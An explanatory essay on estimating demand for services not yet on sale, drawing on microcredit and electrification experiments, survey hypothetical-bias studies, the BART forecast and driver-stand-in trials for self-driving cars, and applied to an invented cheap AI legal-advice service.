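# Estimating demand for a service that does not exist yet: surveys, comparable markets, price extrapolation and induced use

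## What has to be estimated

Estimating demand means working out how much of something people will use at a given price. For something already on sale, an analyst can use sales records to compare what people bought before and after a price change, or in towns with different prices. A service that does not exist yet has no sales records, so the analyst needs another method. Transport planners face this problem when they forecast traffic over an unbuilt bridge, and drug companies face it years before they are allowed to sell a medicine. The problem is awkward for forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because the services they ask about might do the work of a paid professional at a hundredth of the fee, and few markets have seen a price drop that far in one step.

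The forecaster has to estimate demand, the quantity of the service people would use at a given price, quality and effort. A natural first step is to count the people who have the problem the service would solve, but that count measures unmet need, meaning problems that people cannot solve with any service they can now get or afford. Unmet need and demand can differ widely, even in the estimates of people who know their market well.

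### Microcredit in Hyderabad

In 2005, the Indian city of Hyderabad looked like an excellent place to offer microcredit, small loans to people whom banks mostly turn away. In a survey of its poor neighbourhoods, 68% of households owed money. About 63% had borrowed from moneylenders, relatives, friends or shopkeepers, and under 4% from a bank. Spandana, then one of India's fastest-growing microlenders, was ready to offer a first loan of 10,000 rupees (about $200) at 24% a year, a low rate for microcredit. Borrowers had to be women in groups of six to ten who were jointly responsible for repayment.

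*The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on the lender Spandana's expansion. Spandana opened in 52 neighbourhoods chosen at random from 104, and the researchers interviewed about 6,860 households across all 104, generally 15 to 18 months after lending began. Spandana had expected 80% of eligible households to borrow, but in the neighbourhoods where it opened, 26.7% had a loan from any microlender, including its competitors.

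Spandana's own share was lower still. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2014), in an earlier draft of the same paper, put it at 18% after 18 months, and it was still 18% after two and a half years. The low take-up surprised both the researchers and the lender, who had been working with figures of 70% or 80%, according to the Centre for Micro Finance's *Impact Evaluation of Urban Micro-Credit in India*, a 2009 memo from the institute that ran the fieldwork. The sample was also tilted towards higher take-up, because the researchers interviewed only households that seemed likely to borrow, meaning those that had been in the area for at least three years and included a woman aged 18 to 55.

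The mistake had a practical price. The researchers had planned the size of the experiment around the 80% figure, and they concluded afterwards that they had needed more neighbourhoods. (Halving the gap in take-up between two groups roughly quadruples the sample a trial needs.)

Lenders elsewhere also overestimated demand. *Where Credit Is Due* (2015), J-PAL's review of seven experiments, reports loan take-up of 13% in Morocco, 19% in Mexico and 31% in Ethiopia, all much lower than the lenders had forecast. In Mongolia, 50% to 57% of the women offered loans borrowed, but the lender made offers only to women who had already shown interest at a meeting.

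To explain why so few households took the loans, Banerjee and colleagues suggest that most had no project that would earn back 24% a year, or preferred to borrow from people they knew and from moneylenders, who are more flexible about repayment. The experiment did not test these explanations. Either could account for the low uptake, and a count of households short of money would not detect either.

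Family planning offers a more direct test, because researchers have a standard definition of unmet need and have followed the same women over time. A woman has an unmet need if she is fertile and sexually active, wants to postpone or avoid a birth, and uses no contraception. Sarnak, Anglewicz and Ahmed (2023), in *Unmet need and intention to use as predictors of adoption of contraception*, interviewed women who were not using contraception in ten places, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and interviewed them again about a year later. In eight of the ten, unmet need did not predict which women had started using a method. A stated intention to start within the year predicted it in nine, but even in Kenya, where the link was strongest, a woman who intended to start had an estimated chance below half of having done so.

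This comparison holds a woman's stated intention constant. In the raw figures, women with an unmet need did start more often in several places, so the label has some predictive value, but it adds little once a woman has said what she plans to do.

### Where the use comes from

In the Hyderabad neighbourhoods where Spandana opened, the share of households with an informal loan was 5.2 percentage points lower than in the others, and total household debt was not clearly higher. J-PAL reports that 30% of borrowers used part of the money to pay off existing loans. Economists call this substitution, meaning that use moves from an older service to the new one. Induced demand is use that would not have happened without the cheaper or easier service. Some of the Hyderabad borrowing may have been induced, since the estimated effect on total debt was positive, but the estimate is too noisy to be sure.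 A lender that counts only its own clients cannot tell substitution from induced demand.

Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. It is given here as a positive number, though economists often write it with a minus sign. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut brings about 5% more use, and total spending falls. At an elasticity of one, total spending stays level, and above one it rises.

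A published elasticity depends on what counts as the product. A lender that cuts its rate can win clients from other lenders, so its own elasticity may be large even if the elasticity of borrowing as a whole is small. A published elasticity also describes modest changes around an existing price, so people may not respond to a fall from $6 to $3 as they did to a fall from $300 to $290.

### Users, uses and the terms of the offer

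Total use is a product of three numbers:

number of possible users × uptake × uses per user

Uptake is the share of possible users who use a service once it is available. It cannot exceed 100%, but uses per user has no such limit, and evidence about one is often useless for estimating the other. Two years after the first round of interviews in a Hyderabad study, microlenders had spread to the comparison neighbourhoods too, and the shares of households borrowing in the two groups had become much closer. Uptake alone would not have shown that borrowers in the neighbourhoods where microlenders had a head start had loans about 14% larger.

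A demand figure also has to refer to a particular date. In the comparison neighbourhoods, 18.3% of households had a loan from some microlender at the first interviews and about 33% did two years later. Over much the same period, Spandana's own share in its original neighbourhoods did not grow. A figure for "microcredit uptake in Hyderabad" therefore depends on the year and on whose loans are counted.

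The estimate also needs a level of quality. People decide whether to use a service by how good they believe it is, but what happens to them afterwards depends on how good it actually is. Believed and actual quality are close for a loan, because the borrower can count the money, but they can differ more for legal or medical advice, which most people cannot check.

Forecasters also have to estimate the effort a service requires of its users. The Hyderabad loans carried low interest, but a woman had to find at least five others, vouch for their repayments and pay back in weekly instalments. She would still have had to do all of that if Spandana had charged 12% instead of 24%. A forecast based only on the fee will tend to overstate how much a lower fee would increase demand.

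### The legal-advice example

We can try different methods on the same set of invented numbers. In this example, a country has 100 million adults, who buy 10 million legal consultations a year at $300 each. An AI service is about to open that will give equally good advice for $3, and each consultation will take 30 minutes of the user's time. The forecaster has to estimate how many consultations the service will give in the fifth year after launch. That also means finding out whether people will believe the advice is as good as a lawyer's.

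The half hour a user spends on the service limits how far its full cost can fall. Suppose the user values an hour at $20 and a lawyer's consultation also takes 30 minutes. Counting both money and time, the lawyer costs $310 and the AI service $13. The fee falls a hundredfold, from $300 to $3, but the full cost falls only by a factor of about 24. Making the service free would lower its full cost only to $10.

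Substitution can account for at most 10 million consultations, and only if every existing consultation moves to the new service one for one. Any demand above that has to be induced, and the obvious source is legal problems that never reach a lawyer. A consultation that replaces informal advice from a relative counts as induced, since no consultation would otherwise have taken place.

Problems with a legal side are common. In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, Sandefur (2014) surveyed 668 adults in a middle-sized Midwestern city. In the previous 18 months, 66% of them had faced at least one, such as a debt, an eviction or a disputed insurance claim, and the average was 2.1 per adult. If the invented country had the same rate, its adults would have 140 million such problems a year, fourteen times the number of consultations they now buy.

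That 140 million is a rough measure of need, because it depends on how many kinds of problem the interviewer lists. Sandefur asked about 98 situations, while a survey of poor and middle-income households two decades earlier asked about 67. Demand could also exceed 140 million, because at $3 someone might well consult the service four times about one eviction.

Most of Sandefur's respondents did not seem to be held back by a fee. They took only 22% of their problems to somebody outside their own circle, such as a lawyer, a social worker or a city agency. When they did not, the most common reason was that they saw no need for advice (46% of cases). They thought it would make no difference in 24% of cases and mentioned cost in 17%. They described only 9% of their problems as legal, which is a difficulty for a service marketed as legal advice. They went to a lawyer, or thought of going, for 39%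 of the problems they saw as legal and 14% of the others.

Cost looks more important in *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, which draws on a 2021 survey of low-income Americans by the Legal Services Corporation, the body that funds much of the country's legal aid. Of those who had left at least one problem without legal help, 46% gave cost as a reason. This figure is not directly comparable with Sandefur's 17%, because her sample covered all incomes and she counted cases, while the Corporation counted people, who might have several problems and mention cost for only one.

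The same source reports that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 93% of their problems. They sought help for 19% of their problems, so 81 of the 93 percentage points are problems that nobody took to a lawyer. The other 12 are problems for which people asked for help and did not get enough. For 44% of their problems, respondents thought that a lawyer could not help. The 93% figure should therefore not be read as the share of problems for which people are waiting for a cheaper lawyer.

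Kritzer (2007) compared five countries, including the United States and Japan, and found that income had relatively little to do with whether people went without a lawyer. This counts against the idea that poor people would hire lawyers if they had more money, but it leaves open how people at any income would respond to a fee close to zero. Even a well-off tenant may decide that a dispute over a $200 deposit is not worth a $300 consultation, but might happily pay $3.

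*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question. That figure measures uptake of existing chatbots, but not how often each person asks. Davies, a practising lawyer, also describes clients who send 20 pages of AI research with a single question and then pay for the time it takes to check. A cheap service can therefore add to the work of the expensive one as well as reduce it. In Britain, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports that four in ten adults would consider using AI in place of a solicitor for a legal question, which measures willingness rather than use.

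Different people need the estimate for different purposes. The computing supplier needs the total number of consultations, because a substituted consultation uses as much capacity as an induced one. Anyone estimating harm must distinguish the two, since a bad answer may replace a lawyer's good one or a relative's guess. Law firms and regulators need at least a rough figure before launch, while there is still time to hire people and write rules.

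Forecasters can estimate demand by asking people what they would do, or by letting some of them use a stand-in, with a human doing the AI's job at the AI's price. They can also reason from comparable markets, meaning existing or past markets that resemble the new one, or extend the elasticity seen in earlier price changes to the new price. Or they can look at services that became much cheaper and measure how much of the use was new.

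## Asking people what they would do

A forecaster can describe a planned service to people and ask whether they would use it. Economists call the answers stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or pay in a hypothetical situation. Revealed preferences are what people choose when the choice has real consequences. The gap between the two for the same offer is called hypothetical bias, and a survey's usefulness depends on how well the forecaster can estimate it.

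### From a question to a demand figure

The survey starts with a description of the service, which has to state the price, the quality, the effort involved and when payment is due. Respondents will guess at anything it leaves out, and the analyst will not know what they guessed.

The simplest question is about purchase intention, for example "How likely are you to use this in the next year?" Analysts can also ask about willingness to pay, either by asking for the highest price a person would accept or by naming a price and asking for a yes or no. If different respondents are shown different prices, chosen at random, the share of yeses at each price gives a demand curve. In a choice experiment, the analyst shows each respondent several sets of options that differ in price and other features, usually with a "none of these" option, and asks for one choice from each set. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020),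 in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, class this last method as indirect because the analyst works out willingness to pay from the choices.

To turn choices into a forecast, the analyst fits a model. The usual one is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden adapted to forecast travel, as McFadden (2002) recounts in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. It gives each option a score, V, for its average attractiveness. Tastes vary around that average, so people facing the same options choose differently. The share of people who choose option i is

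P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(n))]

Suppose the analyst in the legal-advice example asks people to choose between a lawyer, the AI service and doing nothing. Doing nothing has a score of zero. Each of the other scores is a constant, minus 0.01 for every dollar of full cost, including the user's time. If the fitted constants are 1.1 for the lawyer and −0.15 for the AI service, the scores are:

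- lawyer: 1.1 − 0.01 × 310 = −2.0
- AI service: −0.15 − 0.01 × 13 = −0.28

The exponentials of the three scores are 0.14, 0.76 and 1, which add up to about 1.89. The model therefore predicts that 40% of people choose the AI service, 7% a lawyer and 53% nothing. The analyst can also try prices that were not in the survey. At a fee of $30 instead of $3, the AI service's score falls to −0.55 and its share to 34%.

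The model also predicts where the service's users come from, but that prediction is unreliable. With the same scores and no AI service, 12% of people would use a lawyer and 88% would do nothing. Adding the service takes 40% of each group, because a simple logit model always draws a new option's users from the existing options in proportion to their shares. The model would predict this even if the real service appealed mainly to people who already use lawyers. Its split between substitution and induced demand is therefore an assumption, and the analyst needs other evidence for it.

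### How far people overstate

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers ask people what they would pay for something, then sell the same thing for real money and divide the stated amount by the amount paid. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) pooled 28 studies that used the same type of question for the hypothetical and real payments. These gave 83 comparisons, with a median ratio of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60. The mean is much higher because the ten largest ratios average 10.3, while the other 73 average 1.54. People in a typical comparison therefore overstated what they would pay by about a third, but a forecaster cannot rule out a tenfold overstatement.

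In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) gathered a larger set of 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found broadly similar ratios, with a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found a smaller bias, 21% on average, in 77 studies of ordinary goods and services. Part of the difference arises because they left out public goods, such as environmental protection, which made up about half of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme cases less weight, and dropped two outliers. Their model predicts that asking for the price directly leads to an overstatement of 9% for everyday purchases and 28% for specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing. Legal advice seems closer to specialty goods.

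They found no clear difference between innovations and established products. This offers limited reassurance about a service that does not exist yet, because researchers can measure real payments only for something they can sell. The innovations in these studies were finished products that respondents could buy, and often see or try.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that choice experiments, which ask people to choose between several products, overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Marketing textbooks often advise against direct questions because choosing between products is more like shopping. Murphy and colleagues had found less bias in "choice" formats, but most of those were yes-or-no questions at a stated price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct. Together, the two results favour naming a price and asking for a yes or no.

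These ratios all concern money, but forecasters of uptake need to know whether people who say they would use something actually do. Most of the evidence on that comes from choice experiments. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Eleven of the 18 consumer studies, mostly about food, found strong evidence of bias, as did nearly all of the 14 transport studies. Seven of the ten health studies found little or none, although nine of the ten used people's or institutions' actual decisions as the benchmark.

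Across these fields, many studies found bias in the share of people who opt in but not in the trade-offs between features. In an experiment on beef steaks, hypothetical shoppers greatly overstated how likely they were to buy a steak at all, but gave realistic answers about how much more they would pay for a better one. In an experiment on donations to restore land after wildfires, the share who agreed to give was three times as high when the money was imaginary. This bias is a problem for anyone forecasting demand for a new service, because the share who opt in is the number they most need.

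Trade-offs hold up better than predicted shares, partly because of how the logit model works. Real choices depend on many things that a survey leaves out, so they look noisier, and noisier choices shrink every score towards zero. If an extra hour of effort lowers a score by 0.2 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.01, avoiding an hour of effort is worth $20. Halving both numbers still gives $20, but it changes the predicted shares. In the legal-advice example, halving all the scores leaves the AI service at 39% but raises the lawyer's share from 7% to 16%. Haghani and colleagues report that this difference in noise between stated and real choices is one of the few findings that different fields largely agree on.

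### Electricity connections in Kenya

Few experiments have asked people about an offer and then made the same people that offer. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) describes one that did, on electricity in western Kenya.

In 2013, power lines already ran close to most homes in the study area, but 94.5% of households within 600 metres of a transformer had no connection. A connection cost $398, and most rural households had an annual income below $1,000 per person. When interviewers asked the unconnected households why they had no connection, 95.5% named the price as the main barrier. From these answers, one might have expected most of them to connect at a much lower price.

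The researchers worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities, each made up of the households around one transformer. They randomly chose 2,289 unconnected households, about 15 per community. Half of the communities, with 1,150 of the households, kept the normal connection price of $398. The researchers randomly divided the other 75 communities into three groups of 25 and offered their households a connection for free, $171 or $284, depending on the group. Each household received an official letter from the Authority and had eight weeks to pay the money into its bank account. The offer included basic house wiring at no extra charge. Because they assigned prices at random, the researchers could attribute large differences in uptake to the price.

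Before the letters went out, interviewers had asked the same households about a hypothetical offer. Each household heard a price between $0 and $853, drawn at random, and said whether it would accept a connection at that price. The interviewer then asked whether it would still accept if it had to pay within six weeks. At a price of $171:

- 57.6% said yes to the first question
- 27.2% still said yes with the six-week limit
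- 23.7% paid when they received the real offer

Adding a deadline to the question removed most of the error. The households most likely to switch from yes to no were those with low-quality walls or no bank account. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that many families wanted a connection but could not raise the cash quickly, a problem they could ignore when the question had no deadline.

Much of the gap between 57.6% and 23.7% arises because the first question described an easier offer than the one households later received, so it is not hypothetical bias. For the second question, which described nearly the same offer, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. With roughly 380 households behind each figure, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The close match may also slightly overstate the survey's accuracy, because the survey gave people six weeks and the real offer gave them eight.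 Every household also heard the looser question first, which may have affected its answer to the stricter one.

The interviewers also described connections on credit, and the answers were much less believable. For one package, a household would pay about $128 up front and $27 a month for three years, and 52.7% said they would take it. That is more than twice the share who paid $171 outright, although eight weeks into the credit plan a household would have paid $181 and would still owe more than $900. Stated uptake was also about the same for cheap and expensive packages. An analyst can spot this warning sign without any sales data, because people who really had to pay would care about the price.

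### Correcting the answers

The Kenyan deadline improved the question. Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce hypothetical bias, by changing what respondents read before they answer or by adjusting the answers afterwards. In the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues sort these methods into ten kinds and review 56 tests.

The most common way to reduce overstatement is "cheap talk", a short text before the questions that explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real. It usually lowers the amounts people state, but results are more mixed in studies that also had real purchases for comparison. In one study of food choices, cheap talk reduced the bias without removing it, and in a study of apples most of the reductions were too small to be statistically significant.

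About half of the 56 tests had no real choices to compare with, so they can show that a correction lowered people's answers but not whether the new answers were closer to the truth. A correction that always halved stated willingness to pay would look successful in such a test, even if the original answers had been accurate.

Another approach is to ask people how certain they are of their answers. In one study of donations, people said they would give far more than they did, but the gap disappeared among those who were very sure of their answer. An analyst can use this by treating only the confident yeses as demand. But researchers have not agreed on how confident a respondent has to be, and some adjustments for certainty have made the bias worse.

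Giving people time to think also seems to help. In a survey about vaccines, the half of respondents who were given a night to think stated a lower willingness to pay, and later work on health choices found reductions of up to about 40%. Asking respondents to swear an oath to answer honestly has worked less well in choice experiments, where three of four tests found no effect on willingness to pay. Surveys can also remind people at every question that they can choose none of the options. This targets the decision whether to buy at all, where much of the bias lies. In one test with real purchases, the reminder removed or reduced the bias in what people would pay for particular features of a new food.

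As a group, the corrections appear to work well on prices. In nine studies that measured the bias both with and without a correction, Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.66 without one and 1.18 with one. In Atozou and colleagues' larger collection, the medians were 1.58 and 1.08.

Researchers can also make the answers binding, for instance by picking one of a respondent's choices at random and requiring the respondent to buy it. In a study of a new music streaming service, a binding choice experiment predicted what the same people did five months after launch better than a non-binding one did. Researchers cannot use this method for a service that does not exist unless they can provide a stand-in, because respondents need something to buy.

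### Forecasting from choices people already make

Forecasters can avoid hypothetical questions if people already make choices that resemble the new one. McFadden did this when San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) rail system. In 1972 and 1973, before the system was running, he and his team surveyed travellers and recorded how each person travelled and what the alternatives were, including details such as the number of blocks to a bus stop. They used these choices to estimate how much time, cost and convenience mattered to people. They then described the future train in the same terms and predicted how many people would take it to work.

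The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team predicted 6.3%. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975 and found that the actual share was 6.2%.

| How people travelled to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
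| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

McFadden writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much the system depended on passengers arriving by car or bus. They had also predicted too many bus riders. The near-perfect BART figure was therefore partly luck, and the errors of three or four percentage points for buses and solo drivers are a better guide to the method's accuracy. The official forecast was still much less accurate, at more than double the actual figure.

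The train was new to San Francisco, but people there were already familiar with travel times, fares and walks to the stop. Demand for a $3 consultation with an AI would be harder to forecast this way. Few people have ever been able to choose between a $300 lawyer and a $3 one, so their past choices are weak evidence of how they would respond to a price that low. Records of visits to lawyers also can't show how much people would trust advice from a machine. McFadden thinks well-structured hypothetical questions can help here, because they show how people perceive an unfamiliar product. An analyst could use real choices to estimate how much people care about money and time, and survey answers to estimate how they feel about an AI adviser.

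### When surveys point too low

Surveys sometimes understate what people will pay. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, people stated less than they actually paid. Understatement is more common in transport, as Haghani and colleagues show in the first part of their review. When an American road introduced congestion charges, the tolls drivers paid implied that they valued their time much more highly than they had said in surveys. A Danish experiment with road pricing found much the same. In a laboratory study of unexpected waiting, people's hypothetical choices implied a value of time only 70% as high as their real choices did. One possible explanation for the low survey values is that people are not stuck in traffic when they fill in a questionnaire. Other transport studies, including one of Australian public transport, found the usual overstatement, so a forecaster cannot assume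 that surveys about time will understate its value.

Answers can also go out of date. Haghani and colleagues describe a study in which a choice experiment predicted market shares very accurately at first, but the real shares then changed in ways that the hypothetical data could not reproduce. People who have never used a service cannot say what they will think of it after a year of use, or after their friends have tried it. The legal-advice forecast is for the fifth year after launch, so even an honest answer today may be a poor guide to demand then.

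Questions about AI can understate use by asking about the wrong thing. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer she would not rely on AI for her health, then asks a chatbot about a rash that evening. Her answer may have been sincere, since asking a free question does not feel like relying on the reply. But a forecaster who took her answer to mean she would not use AI would put her use at zero. It would be better to ask what she did the last time a symptom worried her.

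Some researchers now give surveys to language models instead of people. They instruct a model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old tenant with a low income, and repeat this for thousands of invented respondents. This is cheap and lets an analyst try out many wordings before paying for a real survey. But even a perfect match with human survey answers would show only that the model can imitate what people say, so its answers would contain the same hypothetical bias and need the same correction. To test whether the model can predict demand, researchers would have to compare its answers with real purchases, preferably of a product launched after the model's training data ends, because earlier launches may be described in that data.

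### Applying this to legal advice

Suppose a survey describes the $3 legal service and 40% of the country's 100 million adults say they would use it, the same share as in the logit example. If each user consulted it four times a year, the raw forecast would be 160 million annual consultations.

The Kenyan experiment gives two possible discounts for the 40%. Actual uptake was 0.41 times the share who said yes to the loose question (23.7 divided by 57.6) and 0.87 times the share who said yes to the question with a deadline (23.7 divided by 27.2). These give very different forecasts:

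- loose wording: 160 million × 0.41 ≈ 66 million consultations
- tight wording: 160 million × 0.87 ≈ 139 million consultations

Lawyers' existing clients could account for at most 10 million of these, so at least 56 million would be induced in the first case and 129 million in the second. The forecast more than doubles depending on which Kenyan question the legal survey resembles, and an analyst who does not read the wording closely could easily choose the wrong discount.

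Neither discount fits the legal service very well. The Kenyan households had to find $171, about two months' income per person for many of them, and the deadline mattered because it made them think about where the money would come from. Few adults in the legal-advice example would struggle to find $3. They are more likely to be put off by the half hour, to doubt the advice, or not to think of their problem as legal, as respondents did not for most of the problems in Sandefur's survey. A tight question for this service would have to remind people of those obstacles. An interviewer could ask people to recall their last dispute with a landlord or an insurer, then ask whether they would have spent half an hour that week describing it to an AI service for $3.

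The figure of four consultations a year also needs checking. Haghani and colleagues mention a study of beach trips in which survey data reliably estimated how people respond to price but gave a biased estimate of how many trips they would take. If users of the legal service said they would consult it four times a year but did so only twice, the two forecasts would fall to 33 million and 70 million. The Kenyan discounts cannot correct for this, because connecting to the grid is a yes-or-no decision, with no frequency to compare.

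Murphy and colleagues' median ratio of 1.35 is a ratio of prices, and the forecaster needs a ratio of uptake, so it would be a mistake to divide 40% by 1.35 and forecast about 30%. They left out 13 studies that reported only the share of people saying yes.

Suppose 40% of adults say in a survey that they would buy a service at $3, and everyone overstates the highest price they would pay by a factor of 1.35. Someone who would really pay at most $3 then says $4.05, so only people who state at least $4.05 will buy the service at $3. If 38% of adults state that much, real uptake will be 38%, close to the survey's 40%. But if most of the people who said yes stated a limit just above $3, and only 15% stated $4.05 or more, real uptake will be 15%. The same overstatement of price can therefore produce a small or large error in predicted uptake, depending on how many people's stated limits are just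 above the price.

The two ratios also differ in the Kenyan data. When no deadline was set, households' answers implied that a connection was worth about $447 to them on average, about 3.0 times the roughly $147 implied by the prices they actually accepted. Both averages depend on assumptions about households that would pay more than the highest price tested. At $171, stated uptake was 2.4 times actual uptake. For a free connection, that ratio could hardly have been above one, since about 95% of households accepted the real offer.

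## Letting people try a human stand-in

Some future services will do a job that people already do, but much more cheaply. A forecaster can hire people to do that job for a small sample of users and record how much those users ask for. A hired driver can stand in for a self-driving car, and a lawyer on the phone can stand in for an AI legal adviser. Because the users are making real decisions, this avoids most of the hypothetical bias in surveys. But the forecaster has to pay a human wage for work the machine would do almost for free, so these trials tend to be short and small.

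Researchers usually record what the same participants do before, during and after their time with the stand-in, and treat the difference as the effect of the service.

### A driver in place of a self-driving car

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that gave each of 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a driver for 60 hours in one week. The driver used the participant's own car and could take it out alone to collect laundry or fetch a friend, as a self-driving car might. The group's car travel was 83% higher than the average of the weeks before and after. One retiree, who had warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she mostly took short trips near home, more than tripled her car travel.

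Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, report a larger version with 43 households around Sacramento, California. Thirty-four households had a driver for one week and nine had one for two weeks, again for 60 hours a week. The researchers tracked every household car and nearly every adult's phone. They recruited from people who had filled in a regional travel survey in 2018, which gave them a third ordinary week for comparison.

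| Change while households had a driver | All trips | Leaving out trips with only the driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +60% | +33% |
| Car trips | +39% | +12% |
| Trips by any means of transport | +25% | +3% |
| Trips of more than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

Trips with only the driver aboard made up 85% of the added trips and 47.5% of the added miles. Including trips on which the driver carried children, friends or relatives without any adult from the household brings the share of miles above half. Two-thirds of the driver-only trips were pick-ups or returns home. Some commuters, for instance, stopped taking the bus, rode to work in the car and sent it home because parking in central Sacramento was scarce and expensive.

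The participants themselves made only 3% more trips than before, a rise that could easily be chance. If a survey had asked them how often they would go out with a self-driving car, their answers could have been accurate and still missed most of the extra traffic. The researchers detected it because they recorded the car's movements as well as its owners'.

Some of the other results come from very few people. Transit trips fell by about 70%, but only nine of the 43 households had used transit in their ordinary weeks. Miles driven rose 18% in families with children and 121% among elderly participants. In one household, where an elderly person lived with someone whose disability prevented them from driving, miles driven rose 700%. Leaving out that household lowers the overall increase from 60% to 56%.

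### How the results compare with other evidence

Before the pilot, most estimates of how much self-driving cars would add to traffic came from simulations, and these ranged from 4% to 90%. The modellers had to assume how people would behave, for example how much less they would mind an hour in the car if they did not have to drive. Surveys supported some of those assumptions, but respondents had never been in the situation they were asked to imagine. The two driver experiments found increases of 83% and 60%, both towards the top of the range.

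Robotaxis now provide some real data, though they are a different product. A household in the Sacramento experiment had a car to itself all day, whereas a robotaxi customer buys one ride at a time. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found from state filings that the California cars of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, drove about 46% of their miles without a passenger between August 2023 and December 2025. The figure was 47.9% in the filings for July to September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In the Sacramento experiment, empty trips were only 18% of all miles.

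The experiment may still be right about private cars. But a taxi also drives empty to reach its next customer, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% empty driving for ordinary ride-hailing with human drivers. Anyone who had used the Sacramento figure to plan a robotaxi fleet would have greatly underestimated empty driving. A stand-in has to copy how the service will be sold as well as what it does.

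It is less clear whether robotaxis have led people to travel more. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts to track Uber customers in three Waymo markets. Among 268 people who took up Waymo in late 2025, total ride-hailing trips rose 11% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Among people who never tried it, trips fell by about 12%. Uber use fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, which suggests the Waymo rides were mostly additional. But the adopters were unusually heavy riders who chose to try Waymo, and their receipts would not show whether a Waymo ride replaced a bus trip or a drive.

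However, Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise reported in Tidmarsh (2026), *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. Some riders seem to have switched to Waymo, although other things may have changed in the city over the same period.

The driver experiments measured how much each user used the service, but they could not have predicted how many people would take up a self-driving service, because every household that took part got a driver. Uptake of robotaxis is still low. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that, as of February 2026, 5% of American adults had ever ridden in one. Many Americans live where no such service operates, but uptake is also low where one does. A survey by the University of Southern California's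 Schaeffer Center found that 5% of Los Angeles residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used ride-hailing with a driver.

### What can distort a trial

People may use a new service heavily because it is new. The first reason the Bay Area retiree gave for her extra travel was, "I had a chauffeur so I wanted to use it!" Unfamiliarity can also reduce use at first. Some pilot participants took a couple of days to get used to sending the driver on errands, and 66% of those in Sacramento said their time with a driver was too short to settle into a routine. Nine households had a second week, which was meant to help with these problems. Six of them drove less than in the first week, two drove more and one hardly changed, but most of the difference came from single outings such as a trip to San Francisco. A longer trial would help more, especially if the analyst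 drops the first few weeks of data.

A related problem is backlog, meaning needs that had built up before the trial. The same retiree said she had taken longer trips she had been wanting to take for some time. She can clear that backlog only once, so a forecaster who multiplies her week by 52 will overestimate her annual travel. Participants can also save up ordinary trips for the trial. In Sacramento, 34% said they had moved some activities into the driver's week. A moved trip counts twice, because it raises the trial week's total and lowers the baseline.

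Harb and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ordinary weeks on either side of the trial with the 2018 survey week, and found no significant difference in miles travelled. With only 43 households, the comparison could miss a moderate shift. Harb and colleagues also recalculated the 60% increase without trips that began or ended outside the Sacramento region, and it fell to 44%. A better safeguard is to ask people at each use when the need arose, and to count needs that predate the trial separately.

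The price has to be realistic too. The Sacramento households paid for their own fuel, parking and tolls, so they faced roughly the cost per trip of a self-driving car they already owned, but they did not have to buy the car. A trial overstates use if it gives away something the real service will charge for, and the simplest remedy is to charge the planned price. With enough participants, researchers can also vary the price between groups, as in the Kenyan electricity experiment.

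The human driver can also change people's behaviour. In Sacramento, 52% of participants agreed that the driver's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more. One cancelled a late-night trip because she wanted the driver early the next morning. Another chose not to use the service to get home from work at 3 a.m. These answers suggest that the 60% is too low, but they are also stated preferences, from a group where 67% said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars.

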